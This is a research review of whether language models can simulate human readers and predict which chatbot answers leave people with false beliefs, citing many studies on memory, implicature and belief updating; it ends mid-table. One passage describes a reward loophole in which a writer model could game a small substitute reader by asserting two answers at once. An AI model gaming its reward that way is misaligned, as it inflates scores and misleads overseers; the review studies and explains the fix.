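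Models also take in the whole text, whereas De Langis and colleagues' recordings of mouse movements showed that people don't. According to research summarized in *StudentSim* (2026), teachers find simulated students overly attentive.

Finally, models can repeat text in their prompt that people would forget. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. People repeated about seven digits on average, while every model perfectly repeated lists of up to twenty. Asking the models to act as participants in a psychology experiment didn't change their scores on this test, and reminding them that human memory is limited made only a few of them score more like people.

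Perfect memory and attention are enough to make a model score higher than people, even when it has no useful knowledge. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (Leong, Tomlin and Linzen, 2026) used passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the Mirelon, so that nobody could know the answers in advance. The 201 adults who heard the passages got 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Models that were only prompted to act like people scored far higher, and 14 of the simulator setups got every question right.

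In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), a computer model of reading that simulates both eye movements and comprehension also scored far above people on comprehension once its memory limit was removed.

### When the simulated reader knows about the trial

People also find it hard to ignore what they know when they imagine someone who knows less, a problem psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models have a similar problem. In one scene, a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics saying in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model playing the character, however, can translate Spanish. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said.

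Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang measured how often replies revealed the fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they named the fact from the twin. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters revealed what was said in a language they didn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and what was said where they couldn't hear it 72 points more often. Yet most of these models answered correctly when asked separately whether the character could understand or hear the speech.

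Five of six proprietary models did much better, with leaks of 9 points or less in the main tests. But when Zhang changed the wording and arrangement of one set of scenes, leaks from Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points. The most reliable fix was to leave out whatever the character couldn't perceive, which reduced the average leak in a second set of scenes from 61 points to zero.

A developer can apply this fix by giving the simulated reader only the chatbot's answer and the quiz questions, without the trial report or the answer key. But the developer can't withhold a trial covered in the model's training data. Zhang tested only facts hidden in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often a simulated reader would use knowledge from training to answer the quiz.

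A model that has memorized the supplement trial's results will answer "no" to the placebo question whichever text it reads, so the rosy answer passes the quiz. The rosy answer also passes if a model detects that the comparison group is missing and chooses "I don't know".

To check whether the simulator learned about the trial in training, the developer can give it the quiz without any text. Only 18 of 100 human control readers answered "no", so a simulator that nearly always answers "no" probably did. This check wouldn't detect a simulator that just rejects what a text claims more often than people do. To detect that, the developer has to compare its responses with those of people who read the same answer.

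Simulated readers could be somewhat more accurate than people and still be useful to a developer. Suppose 4% of them answer "yes" after reading the rosy answer and 1% after reading the full one. The gap is 3 points, compared with 48 for people, but the two answers are still in the right order, and about 420 simulated readings of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Since simulated readings are cheap, rare errors are a serious problem only if simulated readers make them on different answers than people do.

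A model told exactly what its reader gets wrong can still show knowledge that the reader lacks. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated schoolchildren that teachers use for practice, each with assigned misconceptions. In 130 conversations that each contained at least one departure from the assigned profile, most departures showed more knowledge than the profile allowed. When the researchers recreated those situations with five model setups, the more capable models generally departed from the profile less often.

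This seems to contradict Balog and Bakken, whose most capable models were the least realistic. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues specified each misconception, so a model that follows instructions well could answer accordingly, but "answer as a typical 10-year-old" doesn't specify which questions to get wrong. Detailed instructions are no use for labeling, though. If the developer tells a simulated reader to believe that the supplement beats placebo, the quiz will only show whether the model followed that instruction.

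### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken tried to make a simulated reader's errors come from the reading itself. In their simulator, a language model reads the text and writes down a few statements from it. The model then answers the questions using only those statements, without access to the text.

They tested two versions. In the single-reading version, the model saves up to four statements before it sees any question, following research that puts adult working memory at about four items. In the scanning version, it sees the question first and saves up to two statements that seem relevant. The ranges below cover all six models:

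| Comparison with the pupils | Persona prompt alone | Single reading, four statements | Scanning, two statements | Other half of the pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score | 27–30 points | 3–13 points | 23–28 points | 3 points |
| Distance between spreads of scores | 0.63–0.77 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.42–0.67 | 0.006 |
| Correlation on question difficulty | 0.24–0.33 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.29–0.46 | 0.90 |

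The single-reading version's scores were much closer to the pupils', but it was barely better at matching which questions the pupils found hard. Scanning improved that match more but left the scores far too high. Giving the single-reading version more memory made its scores less realistic, while its match on difficulty stayed level or improved, so no one setting was best for both.

Scanning did best on the 82 questions that required pupils to connect or evaluate information. Its correlation with the pupils on these questions rose to 0.56 and 0.59 in the two models that Balog and Bakken examined more closely. This is encouraging because misleading answers also depend on inference, though the text supported the inferences the pupils made.

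The number of statements kept affected the results more than which statements they were. In another test, the model listed 12 statements and the program kept four at random, and the results were about as good as when the model chose the four itself. Balog and Bakken point out that the statements their simulator stores are still accurate, whereas a child may misremember.

For the supplement, a memory limit could imitate one kind of reader error. If the placebo result isn't among the four saved statements, a model simulating a reader of the full answer will lack the fact that would have corrected its mistake, just like a person who skimmed past that result. But the rosy answer misleads even readers who remember all of it, so forgetting won't make a cautious model draw the same false conclusion.

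### Adding doubt

People often don't know the answer, and those who read the same text don't all respond in the same way. Soós and colleagues built both kinds of uncertainty into their simulated reader, which runs on GPT-4o-mini and works as follows:

1. The program assigns one of five personas, based on response patterns among 30 students. In a group of 30 simulated readers, 8 avoid answering whenever they are unsure, 8 are cautious and remember only the gist, 7 are average skimmers, 4 are overconfident misreaders and 3 are confident guessers.
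2. Before reading, the model judges whether each question is about something familiar. If not, the program records "I don't know". Otherwise, the model answers from background knowledge.
3. The model reads the article and writes two short versions of what this reader might remember, with a probability for each. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities and removes the article.
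4. The model uses this memory to give a probability for every option, including "I don't know". The program then draws the response at random from those probabilities.

Drawing answers at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, matters because a model asked for a single answer tends to give the most probable one every time. If it gives one option a 60% probability and another 40%, 100 simulated readers might all choose the first, whereas random draws would split them about 60 to 40.

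(Tweets follow a slightly different procedure, in which the program records "I don't know" if the model judges that the evidence is unclear.)

Soós and colleagues then tuned the simulator to match the students' shares of correct, wrong and "I don't know" responses. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $P$ is the share of students with each outcome and $Q$ the share of simulated readers:

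$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum P \ln\frac{P}{Q}$$

To see what each part contributed, they started with a model that simply answered the questions and added the parts one by one:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Overall divergence | Divergence per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | – | – |
| Direct answers | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 4.95 | 5.10 |
| Adding personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.90 | 4.98 |
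| Adding the memory summary | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 4.61 | 4.18 |
| Adding "I don't know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.38 | 3.65 |
| Adding stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.02 | 1.93 |

Personas alone had almost no effect. The memory summary removed some of the excess correct answers, and using stated probabilities brought the share of wrong answers much closer to the students'.

The fall in overall divergence from 4.95 to 0.02 exaggerates the improvement. When $Q$ is zero, the formula divides by zero, so a program has to substitute a tiny number. Substituting one in a billion reproduces the published 4.95. With that number, about 4.65 comes from the simulator never answering "I don't know", and only 0.3 from its excess of correct answers. Substituting one in a thousand would have given about 1.6 instead of 4.95. The first three versions apparently had no "I don't know" option,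 so much of the later improvement came from giving the model an option the students already had.

The close overall match also comes partly from tuning the simulator to the students' own responses. Even then, the simulator answered too many questions correctly before reading. Its share of correct answers at that stage was off by 15 points on average, which would be a problem for a developer who wanted simulated control readers.

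The final version's overall share of correct answers was only 3 points above the students', but its share on a given question was off by 33 points on average. It had learned to answer "I don't know" about as often as the students did, but not on the same questions. Its share of "I don't know" answers was off by 27 points per question, compared with 25 for a simulator that never gave that answer.

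### The right number of errors in the wrong places

A simulator can match people's overall error rate and still be useless for choosing between answers. In the invented supplement quiz, the false-belief rates for the rosy and full answers average 34%. Two bad simulators could have the same average:

| Who answered | False after the rosy answer | False after the full answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
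| People | 58% | 10% | 34% |
| Simulator that ignores the text | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Simulator that gets it backward | 10% | 58% | 34% |

Matching the whole spread of individual scores wouldn't fix this, because a person's score records how many answers were wrong, not which ones.

Balog and Bakken demonstrated the problem by randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones in the models' near-perfect results until the average score matched the pupils'. For the two models they tested, the distance from the pupils' spread of scores fell to 0.10 and 0.09, almost as low as with the single-reading memory limit (0.09 for both). But the rank correlation with the pupils on question difficulty was below 0.1, compared with about 0.3 for the memory limit and 0.85 for real pupils. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* describes a similar result in algebra. A simulator with a matched error rate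 looked realistic until the researchers checked where its errors fell.

Leong and colleagues independently tested memory limits, using 27 models and the passages about invented things. People's accuracy rose by 10.6 points when a passage restated each fact, and fell by 5.2 points when it then described another, similar thing. Some simulators with limited memory, especially those that kept statements at random, reproduced people's overall accuracy and both effects.

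None of the models came close to agreeing with people on which questions were hard. Question difficulty had a correlation of 0.94 between two random halves of the human group. In a comparison by model, the highest correlation with people was 0.58, from a small model that kept statements at random. The largest models had correlations near or below zero with the same method. Part of the difference may be because the people listened to the passages while the models read transcripts. There were also only 20 questions.

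Small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, generally matched people best on question difficulty. Training may matter as well as size. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared chat assistants with the base models they were made from, which had only been trained to predict text. The base models better reproduced the variety in how people write in conversations. The study didn't include quizzes, and a base model could still have learned about the supplement trial in training, but it might give the careful answer less consistently.

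### Ranking texts by what readers believe

A developer mostly needs to know which of two texts leaves people better informed. The simulator built by Soós and colleagues correctly predicted that readers would learn more from the fine-tuned system's articles than from the revising system's, but with only two systems, a random guess would be right half the time. Across topics, simulated learning correlated only weakly with human learning. The researchers recommend using the simulator to screen articles during development, not to replace people.

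It also overcorrected for being too accurate on these new articles. Its normalized gains were 0.33 and 0.38, while people's were 0.72 and 0.78. The students used for tuning had closed about three quarters of their knowledge gap when they read news articles, so a good fit to one set of texts didn't carry over to another.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of comparison more directly. They wrote four versions of each of ten fictional biographies, which differed in reading level, repetition or irrelevant details. One hundred people each read one version and answered ten questions without looking back. The researchers then compared pairs of texts to see whether a simulator scored higher on the same text as people did. The best simulator, a small Llama model limited to four memory slots, agreed with people on about 65% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since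 each text had only two or three human readers on average, too few to rank it reliably. But most pairs combined texts about different people, with different questions, and choosing between two versions of the same answer could be harder.

Studies of opinions and misinformation are more relevant to false beliefs than these comprehension tests are. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models profiles of real survey participants and asked them to predict whether each person would believe and share pieces of misinformation. The models' answers followed the broad pattern of the participants' answers but correlated only modestly with them.

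Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's later view from a profile and the person's actual starting view. Five showed no overall lean in either direction, but all six predicted more frequent and smaller opinion changes than really occurred. The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them, a task very close to the judgment needed to choose between the rosy answer and the full one.

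## Do simulated readers misunderstand the same things as people?

Simulated readers only partly share people's misunderstandings. When a language model gets a question wrong, it picks the wrong answer most common among people more often than chance would predict. But models do worse at predicting what people believed before reading, inferring what a text implies, and revising a belief when people would.

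The supplement quiz shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose 58 of 100 people who read the rosy answer say the ingredients made people fall asleep faster, and 58 of 100 simulated readers say the ingredients made people fall asleep more slowly. The false-belief rates are identical. If the developer then adds "Nobody in the trial slept worse", most of the simulated readers may correct their mistake, while all 58 people keep their false belief.

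### Which wrong answer?

Two studies of school questions seem to disagree about whether models make the same mistakes as students. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk gave models from the Qwen and Llama families 3,202 multiple-choice questions in six subjects. At least 50 students had answered each question. The models answered the questions without being asked to imitate students. When they chose a letter, 49–59% of their wrong answers matched the students' most common wrong answer, compared with the third expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. The figure fell to 39–44% when the researchers instead scored each option by how probable the model found its text, without showing it the other options.

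These percentages leave out every question that the model got right. Multiplying them by the number of wrong answers shows how often a model made the students' favorite mistake across the whole set:

| Model, choosing a letter | Wrong answers out of 3,202 | Share of wrong answers on the students' top distractor | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Qwen (0.5 billion parameters) | 1,781 | 51.6% | 29% |
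| Largest Qwen (72 billion parameters) | 435 | 59.3% | 8% |

The largest model's mistakes are the most human-like, but it made only 435, and the questions it got wrong may be unusual. Some probably have an especially tempting distractor, and a few may have an incorrect answer key, in which case the model and the students who chose the same answer were right.

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten models simulate classes of American students at four levels of ability, usually with 300 students per class, and answer 631 mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The three best models' averaged results predicted the share of real students who answered each question correctly, with correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. But with individual models, the most popular wrong answer was the same for simulated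 and real students on only about 31–47% of questions.

Acquaye and colleagues compare this match rate with a chance level of 20–25%, which counts the correct answer as a possible guess. But the most popular wrong answer must be one of the three or four wrong options, so a random guess among those would match 25–33% of the time. The worst models match only slightly more often than that.

A simulated class can predict a question's difficulty well without making the same mistakes as real students. If half of each group answers correctly, the simulation has matched the difficulty exactly, even if most of the real students who got it wrong chose option A and most of the simulated ones chose option D.

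The two match rates also measure different things. Liu and colleagues looked only at questions a model got wrong, using its one answer to each. Acquaye and colleagues asked models to act out errors, even on questions the models could solve, and compared a whole class's most common mistake. Mathematical errors may also be harder to match, since many slips can lead to a wrong number. The match was weakest in algebra and strongest in measurement.

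A quiz developer's task is closer to that of Acquaye and colleagues, because the simulator has to show which false belief an answer causes even when the model itself wouldn't be misled. Their results do support simulating readers rather than asking a model to estimate how many people will err. When they asked models directly what percentage of students would get each question right, the correlations with the real percentages were close to zero.

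### Where readers start

What a reader believes after reading depends partly on what they believed before. In the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, the simulations of people reading Reddit comments were reliable only when each model received the real person's starting opinion. When the models had to infer that opinion from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six inferred too few strong opinions, and their predictions of people's final opinions then differed systematically from the real ones. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference in the three models tested without them.

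Even with the right starting opinions, models were often wrong about individuals. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average error, about 0.01 points on a five-point scale, because its overestimates and underestimates canceled out. Its individual predictions were off by an average of 0.82 points in either direction. A developer can tolerate errors that cancel out, because the false-belief rate describes a group. It is more worrying that most of the models predicted too many neutral opinions. A neutral reader doesn't count as holding a false belief, so this error would make a misleading answer look safer than it is.

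In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 12 open models and 341 people. Each person had rated how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings and reasons, and been allowed to revise their own rating. The models received each person's demographics and personality scores and went through the same steps. The models' initial ratings correlated at most 0.31 with those of the people they simulated.

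The models then changed their beliefs more than people did, mostly in the direction of the group. Among people, the gap between their own rating and the others' average correlated at about 0.32 with their revisions. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55. Because each model generated the initial belief that it revised, the experiment can't fully separate a tendency to follow others from the effect of a poor initial belief.

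These results make it hard to predict which way a simulated reader will err. If it is too accurate, it would reject the rosy answer's false implication, but if it tends to go along with others, it might accept it. Proma and colleagues found some sign of both. Two thirds of their statements were false, and models that reason before answering rated the statements 1.45 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.25 for people and 2.55 for the other models. The researchers suggest that reasoning may have helped models spot the false statements, but they didn't test this.

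A developer can base simulated readers' starting beliefs on those of the control readers. In the supplement example, the developer could tell 22 of 100 simulated readers that they start with the false belief, 18 that they start with the true one, and 60 that they have no idea. But Pohl and colleagues matched each model to one person, so their results don't show whether matching a group's overall mix of beliefs would work as well.

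People differ in dialect as well as in starting beliefs. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real people with simulated customers on the same shopping tasks, using a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real Americans by 15 percentage points on average across levels of difficulty. The gap was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study measured task completion, not comprehension, but a simulated reader could likewise share one group's misunderstandings and miss another's.

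### What a text implies

The rosy answer misleads through what linguists call an implicature, a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding something, as the corrected answer does with its sentence about the placebo group.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested people and models on 271 implicatures and their cancellations. In one example, Bo offers to help and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This suggests that Bo could buy them, but Aya cancels the suggestion by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now. The researchers recruited 90 people with undergraduate degrees. Five people rated each item with the cancellation, and five rated it without.

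| Kind of implicature | Items | People recognized | Best model recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" suggesting "not all", in real conversations | 46 | 100% | 100% |
| Unstated causes in newspaper articles | 31 | 90% | 94% |
| Short invented dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% |
| Other implicatures in real conversations | 50 | 78% | 60% |

The gap between models and people was wider when the task was both to recognize the implicature and to lower belief in it after the cancellation. People did both in 90% of the invented dialogues and 72% of the real conversations, while the best model did both in 76% and 40%. GPT-5.4 lowered its belief after a cancellation in only 32% of the real conversations, although it kept its belief after an irrelevant remark in 96%. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated that model's belief from ten sampled answers per item, so they could have missed small changes.

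If a simulated reader has the same trouble, it may respond identically to the rosy answer and the corrected version, and the quiz will wrongly show that the added sentence makes no difference.

The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. People were counted as recognizing an implicature when their average rating for it was above their usual rating, while a model had to assign "true" a higher probability than "false". Averaging five people's ratings also removes individual mistakes, so a single person would probably score lower than the table suggests.

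The models got some items right from prior beliefs instead of from reading. Two models got all 46 "some" items right without seeing what the speaker had said. A claim like "not all places do this" is usually true, so a model can answer correctly without inferring it from the speaker's words.

In a smaller comparison, *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) tested five models on prompts the researchers had written. GPT-4o came closest to people's interpretations, and the smaller models' weaknesses varied by type of prompt.

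All of this evidence is about what a speaker meant, whereas reader quiz questions are about what is true. A model may recognize that the rosy answer suggests a benefit without concluding that there is one. The texts in these experiments also don't leave out a fact that would change the conclusion, so the results apply more directly to what the rosy answer implies than to what it omits.

### Reading too literally

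A model can also miss an implication by reading a word literally. If a chatbot writes that some users got headaches when all of them did, the sentence is true, but most people will conclude that other users didn't get them. A literal reader will answer that it can't tell whether anyone avoided them.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, affects how literally models read words like "some" and "or". They gave models sentences like "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play, which is the everyday reading. In 30 of 40 open models, and in GPT-5, more thinking led to significantly more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 gave the everyday reading of "some" 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

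The researchers also cut off the thinking at different points and forced an answer. The smaller Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all", the everyday reading, in 36% of cases with no thinking, 52% after 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and 1% once it had finished thinking.

This looks inconsistent with the perfect scores on "some" in the work of Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues. The results probably differ because their items came from real conversations, where "not all" was usually plausible anyway, while a model can't rely on that with a sentence like "Some boys play".

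Switching thinking off isn't enough to fix the problem, because thinking often helped with indirect answers. For example, someone asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" may reply "I wore gloves", which means no. On one set of indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points. The rosy answer is also indirect. Someone asks whether the supplement helps, and the chatbot replies with a number that suggests yes. Thinking could therefore help a simulated reader recognize that implied yes but make it worse at recognizing what "some" implies.

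The effect also varied by model and by question format. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the everyday reading of "some" 21 points more often in a yes/no question but 5 points less often when the question had three options. Kou and colleagues tested no people, so their experiments don't show which setting comes closest to human readers.

### How likely is "possible"?

Health answers are full of words like "likely" and "possible", which suggest a probability without stating it. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 such expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers to the rest. The largest gap was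 for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people.

Some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about even odds, a split that the human average doesn't show. If those readings were 5% and 50%, an average of 37% would mean that roughly 3 people in 10 chose the lower one. A simulator that always answers 50% would match the majority but none of the rest.

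Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it described something they believed was true than when it described something they believed was false. People did this too, but much less. A model that doubts that the supplement helps may therefore read "it is likely to help" as a weaker claim than people do, even though models usually give "likely" a higher number than people do when the word stands alone.

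### Small words and warm words

People misunderstand partly because they skim, and limiting a simulated reader's memory imitates this only roughly. Models can also misread in a different way, by missing small changes in wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short moral scenarios and changed a few words, or even one letter, to alter the meaning. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which was changed to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

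Across all the scenarios, the change in wording shifted the average rating by 2.20 points for 374 people and by 0.42 to 1.25 points for four models. Schröder and colleagues think that models respond more to a text's resemblance to familiar text than to its meaning. That explanation is a conjecture, and newer models may react more to such changes. The changed scenarios were also deliberately odd, but the corrected answer about the supplement differs from the rosy one by a single sentence, so a developer should check that a simulator reacts to edits of that size.

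There is less evidence about tone, and the idea that people infer more than models do from a warm or confident tone is still a guess. The models failed to rank the Reddit comments as people did, which may mean that models miss what makes writing persuasive. But people also disagreed with each other about which were convincing, so even a perfect model of the average reader would have matched individuals poorly.

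Models sometimes react to wording that has little effect on people. Pohl and colleagues showed half their participants the statement that everyone should receive a universal basic income, and the other half its opposite. After people read the comments, their support for a basic income fell by about the same amount with either wording (0.43 and 0.36 points). In the simulation with Gemini 3 Flash, support fell by 0.54 points with the first wording and 0.05 with the second. A quiz developer could detect this problem by asking the same question in two opposite forms.

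### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If people and simulated readers respond differently to the rosy answer, the developer can change one thing at a time and give each version to both:

| Suspected cause | Change to the text | What would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior beliefs | Use an invented supplement and trial | The simulator's responses move closer to people's |
| Skimming | Put the placebo result first instead of last in the full answer | People's false beliefs fall, but the simulator's hardly change |
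| Tone | Replace warm words with neutral ones and keep every fact | People's false beliefs fall, but the simulator's hardly change |
| Literal reading | State outright that the supplement works | The simulator changes from "I don't know" to the false answer |

The last test should also use the invented supplement. Otherwise, a simulator that still answers "I don't know" might have understood the claim but rejected it because of what it learned in training.

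Detecting a drop in people's false-belief rate from 50% to 30% takes about 90 new readers per version. That is too expensive to do for every prompt, but a developer could do it for a few prompts of each kind. The appropriate repair would depend on the results. Giving the simulator the control readers' starting beliefs may help if its prior beliefs differ from people's, but won't help if it interprets "some" too literally.

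### When related models write and read

If the same model writes and reads an answer, or the two models come from the same family, the simulated reader is more likely to miss misunderstandings that people would have. The writer and reader may interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way, so the reader's quiz answers would show no misunderstanding.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "All the participants didn't fall asleep faster," meaning that not everyone did. That is true, but the sentence can also mean that nobody did. If 40 of 100 people read it the second way, the false-belief rate is 40%. A simulated reader built from the same model may read it as intended 98 times out of 100, for a rate of 2%. Running more simulated readers only makes the 2% estimate more precise. An unrelated model may also read the sentence as intended, but it is more likely to reveal the second meaning. The problem gets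 worse if the same model also drafts the quiz, because it may leave out the question of whether anyone fell asleep faster.

The moral scenarios offer some evidence that related models read alike. One of the four models, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained further on about 10 million responses from people in psychology experiments. On the reworded scenarios, these were the correlations between average ratings:

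| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and CENTAUR, which was made from it | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI | 0.91 |
| A Llama-based model and an OpenAI model | 0.71–0.84 |
| A model and people | 0.46–0.64 |

Even after training on many human responses, CENTAUR gave ratings that were much closer to Llama's than to people's. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 scenarios, and rating someone's ethics is a different task from resolving an ambiguity.

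Seshadri and colleagues provide a weaker hint. The shopping assistant's success rate varied least between runs when GPT-4o played both the assistant and the customer. The standard deviation was then 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for three other customer models. The researchers suggest that a closer match between the two models may make results more stable, but they ran each combination only three times, so the difference could be due to chance. Two models that share a misreading would produce a score that is stable but wrong.

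Words of probability could cause the same problem even when the chatbot and the simulated reader are unrelated models. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values people assign to 115 expressions of uncertainty and compared them with how models use the words in their own answers. Models often wrote "possible" when their uncertainty was lower than the word conveys to people. Petridis and colleagues found that models also read "possible" as more probable than people do. A chatbot could therefore write that a benefit is "possible", meaning about even odds, and a simulated reader would understand it as intended, while many people would infer a much lower chance.

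Later training can make models from the same family interpret sentences differently. Kou and colleagues found that a Qwen model took "some" to mean "not all" in 41% of cases, while a version trained on another model's reasoning did so in 86%. A developer should therefore test how a particular writer and reader model handle ambiguous sentences instead of inferring this from the models' names. Choosing a reader from another family is still sensible, but it may not be enough, since on the moral scenarios even unrelated models agreed with each other more than with people.

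## What happens when a model is trained on a simulated reader's answers?

A model that trains on a simulated reader's answers gets better at informing that reader. When researchers also tested human readers, they benefited too, though sometimes only a little. But the texts in those experiments mostly either stated the relevant fact or got it plainly wrong. None of the experiments tested half-truths like the rosy answer about the sleep supplement.

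### Rewarding the writer for the reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, gave an early demonstration with Llama 2 7B, a small model that is now old. They wanted it to write paragraphs that leave readers as confident as the facts justify. They took trivia questions with known answers and turned each one into a request for a paragraph on the topic. The model wrote the paragraph, and a reader used it to give a probability for each possible answer to the original question. If $p$ is the probability the reader gave to the true answer, the writer's reward was

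$$\text{reward} = \ln p$$

The highest possible reward is 0, when the reader is certain of the truth. The reward falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

Suppose the model has to write about a novel and can't decide between two authors, A and B. In cases like this, A is right 70% of the time. The paragraph can make the reader more or less confident in A:

| Reader's probability for A | Reward if A is right | Reward if B is right | Average reward |
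|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

The model does best by conveying exactly 70%. In general, if A is right with probability $q$, the average reward is $q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = q$. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The rule would not be proper if the reward were the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The model would then average 0.70 by conveying 100% and only 0.58 by conveying 70%, so it would learn to sound certain.

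The log score also penalizes an empty answer, because a reader who learns nothing gives the true answer a low probability.

Before the reward training, Llama had to learn to express doubt. Band and colleagues had it write eight paragraphs on each topic, then had Claude 2, a larger model, merge them into one. The merged paragraph stated each claim with a confidence that reflected how often it had appeared, so a claim found in six of the eight might be stated with 75% confidence. They then trained Llama on the merged paragraphs.

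### A small reader for a long training run

The reward training ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or 768,000 paragraphs in total. Band and colleagues later paid people 85 cents per reading task. At that price, hiring people to read all the paragraphs would have cost about $218,000, even if each task covered three paragraphs.

Claude 2 could have read all the paragraphs instead, but Band and colleagues wanted a method that would scale without calling a large commercial model at every step. They had Claude make forecasts from paragraphs on 20,000 other questions and trained a substitute reader to imitate those forecasts. The substitute consists of two small models. One, with 3 billion parameters, lists the possible answers it finds in the paragraph, and the other, with 7 billion, gives each answer a probability. Band and colleagues argue that small models can do this because a paragraph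 that lists the possible answers with percentages is not hard to read.

The substitute created a loophole because it rates each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 100%. If a paragraph led it to give 100% to both A and B, the writer would get the maximum reward of 0 no matter who wrote the novel, while an honest 50–50 paragraph would get −0.69. Band and colleagues closed the loophole by subtracting five times the gap between the total and 100%, which reduces the reward for the double claim to −5.

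### Results with simulated and human readers

Band and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident readers are and how often they are right. If readers are 80% confident in 100 answers and 60 of those are correct, the gap is 20 points. They compared three versions of the model on trivia questions:

| Training | Correct, people | Calibration error, people | Correct, simulated readers | Calibration error, simulated readers |
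|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 59.6% | 40.4 points | 63.3% | 36.7 points |
| Taught to state its confidence | 57.4% | 16.3 points | 61.0% | 16.6 points |
| Then rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 11.6 points | 64.7% | 10.8 points |

This test used Claude 2 as the simulated reader, while training used a small substitute, so the model had learned more than how to score well with that one substitute.

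Most of the improvement came before the reward included any reader's forecast. The first version almost never expressed doubt, so readers took its answers as certain, and its calibration error was the share of answers it got wrong. Learning to state confidence removed 24 points of error for human readers, and the forecast reward removed another 5. The 95% intervals for human readers before and after the forecast reward overlap slightly (13.5 to 19.2 points and 9.1 to 14.5), but the difference is clear with simulated readers.

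The forecast reward also helped on subjects outside the training data, though only simulated readers took those tests. On biomedical questions, calibration error fell from 38.9 to 34.2 points. The remaining error is still large, and nearly all of it must be overconfidence, since only 39% of the answers were correct.

The human test covered 1,008 questions, with one paragraph from each version of the model. The readers were unusually careful. Of 117 candidates, 32 passed a first test, and Band and colleagues hired the 15 who did best on a second, hour-long test. They later dropped five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. Dropping them may have removed careless work, but it also makes people and Claude look more alike.

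Even so, Claude's reading of the paragraphs differed noticeably from people's:

| Paragraphs from the model rewarded for forecasts | Two people | A person and Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
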